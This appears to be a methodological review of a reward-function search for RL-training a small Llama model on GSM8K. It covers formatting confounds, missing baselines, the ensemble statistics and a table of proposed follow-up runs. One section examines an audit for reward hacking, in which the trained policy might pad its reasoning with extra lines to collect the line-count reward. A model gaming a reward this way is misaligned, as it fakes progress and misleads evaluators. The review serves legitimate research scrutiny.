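A policy can raise its accuracy on this test by solving more problems or by putting more of its answers inside the tags that the scoring program requires. To separate the two effects, Ahmadi and colleagues rescored some policies with a flexible program that also accepts a number outside the tags.

| Rewards added to the base rewards | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
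|---|---|---|
| Five, one from each round | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Top five | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Top three | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Winner alone | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| None | 43.8% | Not reported |

Each of the three best rewards scored about 0.785 in F1 on its own, but the ensemble of all three scored only 0.738. Under flexible scoring, this ensemble has the highest accuracy of the four. Its recall implies that the strict program could not read about 19% of its answers, compared with 8% for the best ensemble, and the two were equally accurate on the answers it could read. So the F1 scores of similar sets of rewards can differ by several points just because one policy uses the tags less reliably.

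The last row is missing the most important number, the accuracy under flexible scoring of the policy trained on the base rewards. If that were also about 67%, formatting would explain the whole gain. Results for the other candidates suggest it was lower. Most of them had a recall above 0.8, and with a recall of 0.8 the base policy would have left about 11% of its answers unreadable. Even if all of those were correct, its flexible accuracy would be only about 55%, and formatting would explain at most 9 of the 21 points.

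That estimate assumes the base run was like the others, and results elsewhere vary widely. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) rescored stored answers from released models, before and after reinforcement learning, with a program that reads an answer whether or not it is in the expected box. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, this removed 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside maths. On GSM8K and a second maths test, formatting made almost no difference, because the models already put nearly all their answers in the expected box before reinforcement learning. Llama did not already use Ahmadi and colleagues' tags that consistently before its training.

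*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at short runs with GRPO, the same learning algorithm. Training on GSM8K raised accuracy on a harder maths test by 13 points under strict scoring but only 3 under lenient scoring. The model's internal features that grew with the reward were mostly for line breaks, paragraph boundaries and the markers between reasoning steps, which a reward that counts lines would also encourage.

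The most serious problem is that, in Meta's own testing, the untrained model scored about 10 points higher on GSM8K than any of the trained policies in the table, even when those policies were scored flexibly. Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B* model card, which also covers the 3-billion-parameter version used here, reports 77.7%. The tests differ because Meta put eight worked examples in the prompt, and Ahmadi and colleagues compressed the model to 4-bit precision. Compression alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Meta's own compressed versions scored between 72.9% and 77.9%. Neither of the main results tables in the search paper includes the untrained model.

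The search may therefore have recovered an ability that the prompt, the tags or the base rewards had suppressed. The best and worst rewards fit this explanation, because the best one rewarded the model for writing out its working and the three worst all discouraged it. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the three failures to penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct, but the worst of the three gave its bonuses only for correct answers. If writing out the working is what matters, eight worked examples might achieve more than 40 hours of searching.

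The same figure undermines another result. Ahmadi and colleagues report that their trained model beats five others with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the best of which scored 63.4%. But they trained their model on GSM8K questions, chose the rewards by test score, and left the model they started from out of the comparison.

### Ensembles and the random control

Ahmadi and colleagues tried seven ensembles. The five large ones, with five to ten added rewards and 500 training steps, scored between 0.782 and 0.795. They compared the ensembles using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one policy gets right and the other gets wrong. After a Bonferroni correction for 21 comparisons, they found no significant differences among the five large ensembles. They also note that the top ensemble's lead of 0.006 over the next is smaller than the seed noise, and they rightly describe the advantage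 of choosing one reward from each round as exploratory.

They are less careful when they conclude that ensembles train better than the best single reward. A master's thesis on the same search, *Search-Based Reward Function Optimization for LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, 2026), reports an advantage of 0.0083 in F1, which is also less than one standard deviation between seeds. Averaged over its three seeds, the best ensemble scored 0.785, slightly below the winner's 0.787. The winner's score is probably a little too high because it was the best of 50, so the two are effectively tied.

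As a control, they trained on the base rewards plus five of the 50 drawn at random, and F1 fell to 0.047. They take this as proof that ranked feedback produced the gain. But the draw included the reward for very short reasoning, which had already scored 0.059 alone, and they name it in their supplement as the main cause of the collapse. A random five has a 28% chance of including at least one of the three disastrous rewards. The result illustrates how one bad reward can ruin an ensemble, but it is very weak evidence about how five ordinary rewards would compare with the top five.

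This control also could not have tested the feedback, because all 50 rewards came from a search that used it. The evidence for feedback is that the average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. But one disastrous reward lowers its round's average by about 0.05, more than the entire rise. The three best rewards all came from the last two rounds, but that would happen about 6% of the time even without feedback.

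### The reward-hacking audit

The obvious way to exploit the winning reward is to pad the reasoning with extra lines. Ahmadi and colleagues checked for this in the trained policy's answers to the test questions. The policy wrote six lines in a typical answer, twice what it needed for full points. Correct answers averaged 6.5 lines and wrong ones 5.5, and 63% of the lines in correct answers contained arithmetic, compared with 51% in wrong ones. They conclude that simple padding is unlikely but say the audit doesn't rule out subtler exploits.

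This is more checking than many reward searches get, and the conclusion seems fair. The reward doesn't count blank lines, so the model couldn't gain by adding them, and the arithmetic figures make it less likely that the lines are filler. But the audit doesn't include a comparison with the policy trained on the base rewards alone, so we can't tell whether the reward changed how the model reasons or whether it would have written six lines anyway.

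The audit also suggests that the line-counting reward has most of its effect early in training, while some answers still have little or no reasoning. At least 90% of the trained policy's answers have three or more lines and so earn the full 3 points. When all four answers that GRPO compares earn full points, the reward gives none of them an advantage. By the end of training, that should be true for about two thirds of questions or more.

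### Verdicts and the missing runs

One training run takes 40 to 50 minutes on a single graphics processor, so five runs take about four hours. A few runs would be enough to answer most of the open questions.

| Claim | Verdict | What would settle it | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large ensembles beat the base rewards on F1 | Very likely true, but the size of the gain rests on one baseline run | Five new seeds for the base rewards | 4 |
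| The winner alone beats the base rewards | Probably true | Five new seeds for the winner | 4 |
| The winner improves mathematical reasoning | Open | Flexible scoring of the base policy, better prompts for the untrained model, and five runs with the winner's scores shuffled as a placebo | 4, plus scoring |
| Choosing by rank beats choosing at random | Plausible, but the control doesn't show it | Five random draws that leave out the three disasters | 4 |
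| Feedback between rounds produces better rewards | Not shown | A second search for 50 rewards without feedback | 40 |
| Ensembles beat the best single reward | Not supported | Two more seeds for the best ensemble, compared with the winner's new runs | 1.5 |
| The winner doesn't cause simple padding | Supported | The same line counts for the base policy | Scoring only |
| The trained model leads its size group | Not supported | The same prompts for every model, including untrained Llama | Scoring only |

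Two further checks would show how well the winning reward generalizes. The first would train a model from another family on the base rewards, with and without the winner, using three seeds each, and would take about 4.5 hours. The second would use runs of 2,000 steps, as Ahmadi and colleagues suggest, and one such run with the winner and one without it would take about six hours. Longer runs can behave unexpectedly, as in one Verma describes where the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

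Apart from the second search, all of this takes about 27 hours, less than the original 40. *WATERFALL* (2026), another reward search, trains each valid candidate on five or ten seeds, which would have taken 200 to 400 hours here.

The checks that need no training should come first. If untrained Llama, compressed the same way and given eight worked examples, scores well above 67%, a designer who only wants correct answers should use the better prompt, and most of the other runs become unnecessary. If it doesn't, the new runs are worth doing, and every policy should also answer questions the search never used, such as those in GSM-Plus.
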